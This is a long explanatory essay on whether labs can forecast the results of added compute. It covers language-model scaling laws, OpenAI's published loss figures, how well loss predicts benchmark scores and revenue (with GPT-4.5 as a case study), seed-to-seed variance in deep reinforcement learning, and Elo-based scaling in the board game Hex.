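Bi and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek ran a more detailed test in *DeepSeek LLM* (2024), forecasting the training settings as well as the loss and the split of compute between model size and data. Several combinations of batch size and learning rate usually work about equally well, so they kept every combination whose loss was within 0.25% of the lowest and fitted power laws to those. The best batch size grows with compute C as C^0.33, and the best learning rate shrinks as C^(−0.125). With each tenfold increase in compute, the best batch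 size is about 2.1 times as large and the best learning rate is about a quarter lower. They fitted these laws on runs of up to 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, then searched again at 10²⁰ FLOP and found that the predicted settings were in the middle of the region that worked well.

To predict loss, Bi and colleagues did test runs at eight compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, trying about ten splits between model size and data at each. They extended the resulting curve to predict the losses of two DeepSeek models, with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters, each trained on 2 trillion tokens. Both losses were close to the predictions, although the larger model used more than a thousand times the compute of the largest test runs.

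Together these two cases are good evidence that a competent lab can forecast the loss of its next run, but they are not a random sample. Both companies published the forecast and the result at the same time, and a lab whose forecast failed would have little reason to tell anyone. Still, labs have continued to rely on the method. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 study and now chief science officer at Anthropic, still recommends it, calling loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

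### A new recipe needs a new curve

Bi and colleagues also repeated their experiment on how to split compute between model size and training data, using three collections of text. The exponent for model size was 0.45 on an early version of DeepSeek's data, 0.52 on a later version and 0.58 on OpenWebText2, a smaller collection that they considered cleaner. With 100 times the compute, the best model would be about 8, 11 or 14 times as large, respectively. They concluded that better text justifies putting more of the extra compute into model size. Scaling model size and data equally is therefore a reasonable first guess, but a lab that changes its data has to measure the split again.

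New recipes can also move the whole loss curve down. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvements in text were equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and the improvements in models to a 3.7-fold increase. They thought loss on a fixed text would be an unfair comparison because the training text varied, so they used ten fairly easy sets of questions, which made the results noisier. Their largest runs used less than a fifty-thousandth of Gopher's compute, so the proportions could be quite different in a large model.

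Choosing between recipes with small runs alone is hard, because an improvement can help more at one scale than at another. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example about mixture-of-experts networks, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Such a design might help as much as using 1.1 times the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP, but as much as using 4 times the compute at 10²⁵. A lab that tested it only at the smaller size might well reject it.

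Hoffmann and colleagues, however, cite an early study from 2022 by Clark and others in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts networks shrank as models grew. Clark's team had trained every model on the same number of tokens, as Kaplan and colleagues had, which may have made the design look worse than it was. To compare two recipes properly, a lab has to fit a separate curve for each, using size, data and settings that suit that recipe, which multiplies the number of small runs it needs.

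### OpenAI's loss record

Labs seldom publish their losses, so for years outsiders could not see how much successive training recipes had lowered the loss in total. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released some of the company's figures as part of a proposal that labs use loss to set shared safety limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the log-perplexity, another name for the loss, of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 and that OpenAI has since reached losses below 0.8.

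Most of the improvement is recent. The evaluation group METR fitted two connected straight lines to the losses plotted against release date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) puts the break between the lines in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or about seven times as fast. If the recipe stayed the same and compute grew at a steady rate, a scaling law would predict a gradual slowdown.

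Some of the pattern could come from the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. If the new tokenizer produces 10% fewer tokens from the same code, an equally good model's loss per token rises from 0.91 to 1.01. That increase is larger than the decline over more than three years of the slow trend. A change in 2024 could have hidden real progress after GPT-4, but it would not by itself produce a steep fall in 2026. The post also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact, which it calls possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

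Another objection is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code exaggerates their progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared 19 models whose parameters anyone can download. He measured their losses on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, correcting for their different tokenizers. The three losses were strongly correlated, so the choice of code may not matter much. He could not run the same check on OpenAI's models.

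If the acceleration is real, it could come from more compute, a better recipe or both. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for about two years, then fixed the problems. In this account, a model finished around March 2026, internally named Spud, combined two years of research improvements. By then OpenAI also had much more compute than it had been using, so it could enlarge the next runs quickly. On this view, the steep line reflects catching up, and there is no reason to expect it to continue at the same rate.

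OpenAI's chart plots loss against date rather than training compute, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the fall was due to a better recipe. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against compute. Suppose the loss starts at 0.90 and follows a pure power law with an exponent of 0.05, the figure Kaplan and colleagues found for web text. Compute alone would then have to grow about 1.6-fold a year to produce the slow trend and about 45-fold a year to produce the fast one. If the exponent for OpenAI's code is 0.10, the fast trend needs only about 7-fold growth a year. All these figures would be higher if the loss had a floor above zero.

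Either way, the record is a reason to be cautious about long-range forecasts. In January 2026, someone extending the trend of the previous three years would have expected the loss to fall by 0.022 over the following year. On METR's later line, it falls by that much in about seven weeks. The difference doesn't contradict any scaling law, since a scaling law relates loss to compute under one recipe, not to dates. OpenAI may have forecast each of these runs accurately just before it began. But a lab planning several years ahead also needs to know how much compute it will have and how good its future recipes will be, and it can't get either from a curve fitted to small runs.

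Better recipes make the forecast wrong in an investor's favor, because the money buys a lower loss than the old curve predicted. Delays in carrying out the runs are worse for the investor. The forecast assumes that a lab can make a training run a hundred times larger without new faults in the software, hardware or data. If gw's account is right, OpenAI could not do this for about two years, and a curve fitted to small models would not have predicted the problem.

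## What predicted loss says about what a model can do

The second premise of the investment argument is that lower loss is worth paying for. A lab that has forecast the loss still needs to know how well the model will do on benchmarks (standard tests of particular skills), whether people will find those skills useful, and whether they will pay more than the model costs to run.

Benchmark scores can change while loss barely does, because loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit that a model can predict only by doing arithmetic. If the model guesses these digits at random, its loss on them is 2.3 nats. Learning to do the arithmetic perfectly would lower its average loss by only 0.00023 nats, which is too small to notice because it is about a hundredth of the usual difference between training runs with different random seeds.

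A model with a high benchmark score may not be useful either, because most benchmarks consist of short tasks with answers a program can check. Even a useful model can lose money if it is expensive to run or a competitor sells something similar for less.

### Sudden abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which language models seemed to improve abruptly. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On one set of arithmetic problems, the smaller GPT-3 models got almost nothing right, and scores began to rise only with the 13-billion-parameter model. Someone extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted near-zero scores for the larger ones too.

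Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. In an invented example, each problem takes ten steps, and an answer counts only if all ten are right. If *p* is the probability of getting a single step right, −ln *p* follows a smooth power law, halving with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Relative compute | One step right | All ten steps right | Expected score on 200 problems |
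|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.03% | 0 |
| 10 | 67% | 1.8% | 4 |
| 100 | 82% | 14% | 27 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 74 |
| 10,000 | 95% | 61% | 121 |
| 100,000 | 98% | 78% | 156 |

Single-step accuracy improves most between the two smallest models, while the test score barely changes. The score rises sharply among larger models, where single-step accuracy improves more slowly.

The jump disappears if the researcher plots the logarithm of the success rate. The chance of ten right steps is *p*¹⁰, so its −ln is ten times that of a single step and also halves each time: 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on. A researcher who had tested only the three smallest models could predict the largest one's success rate, but she would have to measure a success rate of 0.03%, which takes about 3,000 attempts per success. The calculation also assumes that the steps are equally hard and independent of each other, which is rarely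 true of real problems.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the reported jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, occurred under two scoring rules that give no partial credit. When they scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close its digits were to the right answer, the improvement was gradual. Wei and colleagues had already considered scoring as an explanation for the jumps and thought it incomplete, because abrupt gains also occur on multiple-choice tasks.

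I don't think the reply settles the matter for an investor.

A customer usually needs the whole answer to be right, and a program with one wrong line out of ten may not run. Scores that give partial credit make improvement easier to forecast, but the model can still become useful suddenly.

### GPT-4's coding forecast

OpenAI used the logarithm of the success rate to forecast GPT-4's programming ability. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, it tested smaller models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that produce a working program. It then fitted

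−E[log(pass rate)] = α·C^(−k)

to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. E is the average over a group of problems, C is compute, and α and k are positive constants. The ten-step example follows the same law, with k = 0.30.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It recorded its predictions of GPT-4's performance before training ended, using only information from before the run. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the predictions for four other groups were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

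This is probably the best public evidence that a lab can forecast a useful skill, not just loss. But the method works only on problems that every model in the fit solves at least once in many attempts. It can predict how much more reliably a larger model will solve problems that smaller models occasionally solve, but not whether it will solve problems that they never do. OpenAI published no comparable forecast for the bar exam, on which GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth of test takers and GPT-3.5 in about the bottom tenth.

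Some trends change direction. In the hindsight neglect task, a model judges whether taking a bet was a good decision. If someone accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $10, the decision was bad even if she wins. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this task, perhaps because they had learned to judge bets by their outcomes, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have predicted a decline instead of an improvement, and a more lenient scoring rule would not have corrected that error.

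### Two curves instead of one

Many later forecasts use predicted loss to predict benchmark scores. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual method, which fits one curve from compute to loss and another from loss to benchmark score. The loss is often the model's loss on the benchmark's own questions, so each benchmark needs its own pair of curves. The second curve is typically S-shaped. The score stays near chance while the loss is high, rises steeply as the loss falls, then flattens near the maximum.

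Meta used this approach for Llama 3 in 2024. It fitted the first curve to models trained with up to 10²² FLOP, and the second to those models and older Llama 2 models. It then predicted how well the largest Llama 3 model, which used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would do on a set of school science questions. The prediction was only slightly too low.

The older models probably helped a lot, because small models alone may not reveal where the steep part of the curve begins. Suppose two small models have losses of 2.8 and 2.6 on a four-choice test, and the large model will have a loss of 2.1. If the steep part is centred on a loss of 2.2, the small models might score 25.2% and 26.3%, and the large one 80%. If it is centred on 2.0, they might score 25.0% and 25.2%, and the large one 45%. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a score by about 1.4 points, so the small models' scores are too imprecise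 to choose between forecasts of 80% and 45%.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict from loss because they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one, as Schaeffer and colleagues described in 2024. A model might raise the probability of the correct answer from 1% to 2%, which lowers its loss on that answer, but raise a wrong option from 0.5% to 3% and so get the question wrong when it previously got it right. To predict the score, a forecaster would also need to know how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale.

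Lourie and colleagues reviewed published data in 2025 and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also found that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others plateau or get worse. It trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. Because the method needs earlier scores, it is better suited to predicting the rest of a run than to deciding whether to start one.

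Forecasts of average performance can still be fairly good despite these findings. If the errors on 50 tasks are independent and typically about 5 points each, the error in their average is about 0.7 points. Assuming independence is optimistic, because one wrong assumption about the large model could shift many scores together. Averaging also doesn't help a customer who needs the model for a single task.

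The relationship between loss and ability also depends on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found that models with the same loss have similar abilities even if they differ in size or design, as long as the mix of training data stays the same. The relationship differs greatly between tasks and sometimes changes direction. A lab that adds more code to its data therefore can't assume that its old curve from loss to scores still applies. Outside ordinary language, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports that loss fell regularly as models trained on chemical structures grew, but did not predict results in some settings.

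### Equal loss, unequal ability

All these forecasts become less useful when developers change what happens after pretraining. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI's later reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, were trained with much more reinforcement learning and write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

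Kaplan compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

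GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Three successive Claude Sonnet models have nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

The relationship between loss and ability has also changed over time. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures of ability rose about two to three times faster for reasoning models than for others. Those three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Yet Don't Worry About the Vase points out that OpenAI's loss was about the same for GPT-5.2 as for GPT-4 almost three years earlier. When loss began to fall faster in 2026, the capability index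 did not speed up as much, according to 机器之心's account of METR's analysis in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

OpenAI still expects new abilities to appear at particular losses. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) summarizes the company's view that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that further "transformative capabilities" should follow at about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI linked the mathematics to that loss after the fact, and it doesn't specify which abilities it expects next. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

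### The case of GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its "largest and best model for chat yet" in *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025). Outside estimates in Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* put its compute at about ten times GPT-4's. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025) in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* that the company projects performance from all its earlier models and that GPT-4.5 performed as projected for the next tenfold increase. He also said the returns from scaling had not diminished.

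The launch post includes neither the forecast nor the loss, so outsiders could not check this at the time. The losses that OpenAI published in 2026 are inconclusive. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a pure power law with an exponent of 0.05 would lower that to 0.81 after a tenfold increase in compute. GPT-4.5's recorded loss is higher, at 0.876. But if the newer tokenizer produces 10% fewer tokens and OpenAI did not correct for it, that loss is equivalent to about 0.79 on GPT-4's scale, which is below the power-law figure.

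The benchmark results in the launch post were mixed:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Freelance programming (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests, sometimes by a wide margin. Human testers also preferred its answers, though only 57% to 63% of the time. But it lost on three of the tests to o3-mini, a small reasoning model that is 50 times cheaper according to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*.

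The price made these gains hard to sell. The notes in *GPT 4.5* list $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, which are 15 and 10 times GPT-4o's prices. OpenAI wrote at launch that the model was not a replacement for GPT-4o and that it might stop offering the model to developers. About six weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model.

Part of the problem was that customers judged GPT-4.5 against the other models on sale in 2025. It was still a large improvement on the original GPT-4, scoring 69% on a version of the science test where GPT-4 scored 31%, according to Transformer's *Is AI progress slowing down?*. In a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025), Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, argued that pretraining was not "the optimal place to spend compute in 2025" because o1 was better on most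 problems.

GPT-4.5's sales may understate the value of its lower loss. Chen argued that a reasoning model needs knowledge to build on, and OpenAI expected better pretrained models to be a stronger foundation for later reasoning models. If so, some of the value would come from future products, which makes the total even harder to estimate in advance.

A lab in OpenAI's position could therefore forecast the loss closely. It could forecast average benchmark scores roughly, if its test models already did better than guessing and it kept the data and later training similar. Its forecasts of particular abilities were much less certain, especially for abilities that no smaller model had. Revenue also depended on running costs and on what else customers could buy, including the lab's own cheaper models. Lower loss was often worth having, but an investor could not work out from the loss curve how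 much to pay for it.

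## How much results vary when a deep RL run is repeated

The third premise of the investment argument is that labs could not forecast the payoff from compute in deep RL. The most familiar evidence is that deep RL can give very different results when researchers change only the random seed.

### Ten runs of one program

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, used the TRPO algorithm to train an agent ten times with the same settings on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged animal that earns reward for running. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, which compares the gap between two groups with the scatter inside them, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Taken literally, this p-value means that chance alone would produce a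 gap this large in about one split out of 600.

That p-value is too small. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so even the most lopsided division comes up by chance 0.8% of the time. The published figures are averages of tests along the whole learning curve, which isn't standard. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017) had reported the same numbers shortly before, along with a second task, Hopper, where the gap was not significant (t = 2.22, p = 0.18). The experiment is a good warning that an average of five runs can mislead, but it doesn't measure how much single runs vary.

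Another experiment by Henderson and colleagues is more useful for that. They ran four algorithms five times each and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each average episode return:

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 5,037 (3,664 to 6,574) | 1,632 (607 to 2,370) |
| ACKTR | 3,888 (2,288 to 5,131) | 2,546 (1,875 to 3,217) |
| PPO | 3,043 (1,920 to 4,165) | 2,715 (2,589 to 2,847) |
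| TRPO | 1,255 (999 to 1,464) | 2,965 (2,854 to 3,076) |

Repeated deep RL runs gave erratic results for some combinations of algorithm and task and fairly steady results for others. PPO's average score, for example, was uncertain by about 37% on HalfCheetah but only 5% on Hopper. Results also depended on the code. Three published versions of TRPO, run with the same settings, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah, so a forecaster would have had to account for the exact program as well as the algorithm and settings.

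### How many seeds a comparison needs

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two sets of five HalfCheetah runs, all from the same DDPG program, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). They then compared two versions of DDPG that did differ in performance. The first averaged 3,523 points (standard deviation 1,341) and the second averaged 4,905 (standard deviation 990). A test would miss a true gap of that size 51% of the time with five runs of each version, and 19% of the time with ten. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that even 30 runs can be too few if the results are heavily skewed.

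Ranking many algorithms takes far more runs. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran eight algorithms on 14 simple tasks, about 334,000 times for each combination, then drew small samples to see what a typical study would have concluded. Telling the algorithms apart could take hundreds or thousands of seeds. They estimated that reliable confidence intervals would need at least 20 to 50 times the compute of many highly cited studies, which used between one and five seeds.

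In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) trained five recent algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari video games. They then repeatedly picked a few of the runs at random, as if each selection were a separate study. The median score across games, which researchers usually reported, varied so much between selections that some published medians were far too high or too low. An algorithm called DER was probably better than one called OTR, although the published figures had suggested the opposite. Estimating a median precisely took 50 to 100 runs.

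Few researchers can afford that many, so Agarwal and colleagues recommended two changes for studies with three to ten runs. The first is to report an interval instead of a single number:

1. For each game, draw as many runs as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the overall score from this artificial set of runs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

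This is a stratified bootstrap, and it worked well with as few as ten runs per game. The second change is to replace the median with the interquartile mean, which is the average score after pooling the runs from all games and dropping the highest and lowest quarters. An algorithm can score zero on nearly half the games without lowering its median, but its interquartile mean would fall sharply. The interquartile mean also varies less from one small sample to the next.

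These tools make comparisons between algorithms fairer, but they are less suited to a lab that is paying for one run, because the lab needs to know how likely a failure is and the interquartile mean drops the worst quarter of runs. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, proposed reporting the average of the worst runs separately. They also noted that scores during training often form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the final level, so the overall average is a score that hardly any run produces. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, found the same problem after training had finished. On the game Q\*bert, agents trained with one algorithm averaged 2,425 points, which was among their least common scores.

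### Why small differences grow

Three features of deep RL can turn small accidents into large differences.

One is that the agent's own behaviour produces its training data, so an early lucky tactic or poor habit tends to reinforce itself.

Rewards may also be rare. Suppose an untrained agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching a reward in each episode. After 1,000 episodes, 37% of runs will not have found a single reward and will have learned almost nothing, while luckier runs will have been improving for hundreds of episodes. (RL on language models starts from a network that can already do part of the task, which may make this less of a problem.)

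The last feature is that many algorithms learn from their own guesses. DDPG, for example, trains a network to estimate Q, the total future reward that an action will lead to. It adjusts each estimate towards the target

r + γ·Q(next situation, next action),

where r is the reward just received and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The second term is itself an estimate. If γ is 0.99 and the estimate for the next situation is 100 points too high, the target is 99 points too high, and the error spreads back to earlier situations. The agent also chooses its actions by these estimates. Trying an overrated action will usually expose the mistake, but the agent may never retry an action that it underrates.

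This explanation is plausible, but the main cause was different in at least one case. In *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) trained an agent to control simulated bodies from camera images, using 40 seeds on each of five tasks known for high variance. In the walking task, most runs did well, but several had learned nothing halfway through training, and most of those never recovered. The researchers then trained pairs of agents with the same starting parameters and the same first experience, but different random choices after that. Scores within a pair were almost uncorrelated, so a lucky start didn't explain the differences, though chance events slightly later in training still could have.

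The failed runs had a numerical fault. The network passes its output through a function that keeps every action between −1 and 1. When the output is very large, this function is almost flat, so changing the parameters barely changes the action and training makes almost no correction. All the runs seemed to start with this problem, but most recovered.

Bjorck and colleagues limited the size of these outputs and made two other small changes. In the walking task, the standard deviation between seeds fell from 350 points to 6, and the average score rose from 769 to 964. With further changes, the standard deviation between seeds fell by more than two-thirds on average across 21 tasks. Most of the tasks whose scores still varied widely had rare rewards. The researchers tested only one type of agent, but the result is strong evidence that much of the variation came from fixable engineering problems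 rather than from trial-and-error learning itself.

### Repeated pretraining runs

Language-model loss varies far less between repeated runs. Kaplan and colleagues put the difference between seeds at roughly 0.02 nats, and newer measurements are several times smaller. *Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) reports on translation models of eight sizes, each trained with four seeds. The standard deviation of their loss averaged between 0.002 and 0.006, depending on the test text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on three different samples of text. Its loss was close to 3.0 each time, with a standard deviation between 0.0002 and 0.0032, depending on the settings.

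A nat and a HalfCheetah point are different units, so a fair comparison asks how large the noise is next to the improvement from more compute. By Kaplan and colleagues' law, going from 1 to 10 PF-days lowers the loss by about 0.29 nats, roughly 100 times a standard deviation of 0.003. In the experiments by Islam and colleagues, training TRPO ten times longer raised the average return on HalfCheetah from 3,576 to 5,011, with a standard deviation of about 440. On Hopper it raised the average from 2,021 to 2,421, with a standard deviation of about 800 at the end. The noise was about a third of the improvement in one task and twice the improvement in the other. (These standard deviations may include differences between episodes as well as between runs.)

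Benchmark scores are less steady than loss but still fairly repeatable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tests. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained models of five sizes with ten seeds each. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but the models' agreement on individual questions was only about halfway between chance and perfect.

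Pretraining runs can also fail. Two of the ten PolyPythias models with 410 million parameters, the largest size, had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. None of the 40 smaller models did. Much depends on the data and the learning rate. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) shows four runs on deliberately corrupted text that differed only in their seeds. Two of them diverged, meaning that their loss rose and stayed high. With clean text, none of 20 seeds diverged at any model size in the study. In *Straight to Zero* (2025), results varied noticeably between seeds only when the learning rate was constant and very high.

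Nobody has repeated the largest pretraining runs often enough to measure how much their results vary, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls such repeats too expensive. But GPT-4 and DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model both performed about as forecast, which would have been unlikely if repeating a large run gave widely different results.

### Averaging away the noise

The main reply in defence of deep RL is that noisy runs can still have a predictable average. If single runs have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent runs has a standard error of σ/√n. A lab can make this error as small as it likes by adding seeds, although halving it takes four times as many runs.

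The reply is right about the average, but a lab that does one large run gets a single draw. If the results are roughly bell-shaped, the typical error in predicting one further run is σ√(1 + 1/n), which never falls below σ. With the standard deviation of 1,341 that Colas and colleagues measured:

| Runs averaged | Standard error of the average | Typical error in predicting one more run |
|---|---|---|
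| 1 | 1,341 | 1,896 |
| 5 | 600 | 1,469 |
| 20 | 300 | 1,374 |
| 100 | 134 | 1,348 |

Going from 5 seeds to 100 makes the estimate of the average result more than four times as accurate, but barely improves the prediction of the next run's result. For a language model whose loss has a standard deviation of 0.003 nats across seeds, one run is enough for almost any purpose.

The manager with money for one run of 100 PF-days would face both kinds of error. Suppose her game agent's scores vary by 38% between seeds, as in the first row, and the average really does follow a power law. With one test run at each of her four budgets, noise alone would typically make her forecast of the average wrong by a factor of about 1.9. Using 20 seeds at each budget would reduce that error to about 15%. The test runs would then take 22 PF-days instead of 1.1, which is still much less than the big run. The result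 of the big run would still vary by 38% around the average, and she could reduce that only by repeating the big run. Extra seeds at the smaller budgets also wouldn't show whether the power law holds at 100 PF-days, since game scores need not rise smoothly with compute.

She is better off if the variation comes mainly from runs that fail outright, as in the walking task. Suppose one run in five fails and she can recognize a failure halfway through. Stopping and restarting failed runs would add only about 13% to the average cost of a successful one, but she would need money in reserve for the restarts. If she could pay for only one run, she would have a one-in-five chance of being left with half her budget and no working agent.

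## Payoff from compute in competitive games

Some deep RL curves are nearly as regular as the curves for language-model loss. The clearest examples come from games with two opposing sides, because researchers can measure an agent by its win rate instead of its score. These curves are the best evidence against the investment argument's third premise, that labs could not forecast the payoff from compute in deep RL.

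### Rating players by their wins

Elo ratings, which chess tournaments use, turn the difference between two players into an expected result. Player A's expected score against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400)),

where r_A and r_B are their ratings and a draw counts as half a win. A player who is 100 points ahead should score 64%, one who is 200 points ahead 76%, and one who is 400 points ahead 91%.

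Under the Elo formula, player A beats player B with probability γ_A/(γ_A + γ_B), where γ is a player's strength. A player's rating is r = 400·log₁₀ γ. If an agent gains c Elo points with every tenfold increase in compute C, its strength is proportional to C^(c/400), which is a power law. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, note that such laws sometimes went unnoticed because they look like straight lines in Elo.

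Game scores can rise unevenly as skill improves, as in StarPilot. Elo avoids this problem because a 200-point lead means an expected score of 76% for both beginners and experts. It also removes the jumps that appear when an agent always faces the same opponent. For example, if an agent starts 800 points below its opponent and gains 200 points with each tenfold increase in compute, its expected score rises from 1% to 3%, 9%, 24%, 50% and then 76%. Most of the improvement seems to come late, although the rating rises by the same amount each time.

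Elo has weaknesses as a target for forecasts. Ratings are relative, so adding 1,000 points to all of them changes nothing. Elo also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C even more often. This is false in rock-paper-scissors, so Elo ratings would be useless there. In a game with a perfect strategy, ratings must also level off eventually, because no agent can improve on perfect play.

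### Hex on seven board sizes

In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) uses Hex because the board can be any size. Jones trained agents with AlphaZero, an algorithm in which a neural network plays against itself with the help of a tree search. The search looks ahead from each possible move, which makes the play stronger than the network could manage alone, and the network learns from the resulting games.

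Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Each snapshot played 1,024 games against each of its opponents, for a total of about 700 million games. He set the rating scale by assigning zero to MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards of up to 9 × 9. All the training took about 500 GPU-hours.

Jones then plotted the best rating that any agent had reached with each amount of compute. On every board, the curve is flat at first, while agents play more or less at random. It then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute and flattens again at perfect play. The slope is about 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. Jones fitted a single slope to all seven boards, so the equal slopes are partly an assumption, but the lines fit the data well.

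Each extra row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9 × 9 board takes 7⁶, or about 120,000, times as much compute as a 3 × 3 board. Jones also fitted the curves to small boards only and used them to predict the larger ones accurately. The predictions improved quickly as he added more small boards. Zheng and colleagues seem too harsh in listing this study among those that did not validate their predictions, since Jones compared his with results from boards left out of the fit. He did, however, settle on the shape of the curve after trying several.

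Jones had wondered whether strength would jump when an agent discovered some key insight, but he saw no sign of this. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two-thirds of its games. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out to him that a toy model gives the same win rate. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws as its opponent has a two-thirds chance of winning. This kind of independent sampling gains exactly 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, according to *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), so the Hex agents did slightly better. Jones suggested that an agent might in effect hold a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, but he regarded the match as a coincidence until someone found it in other games.

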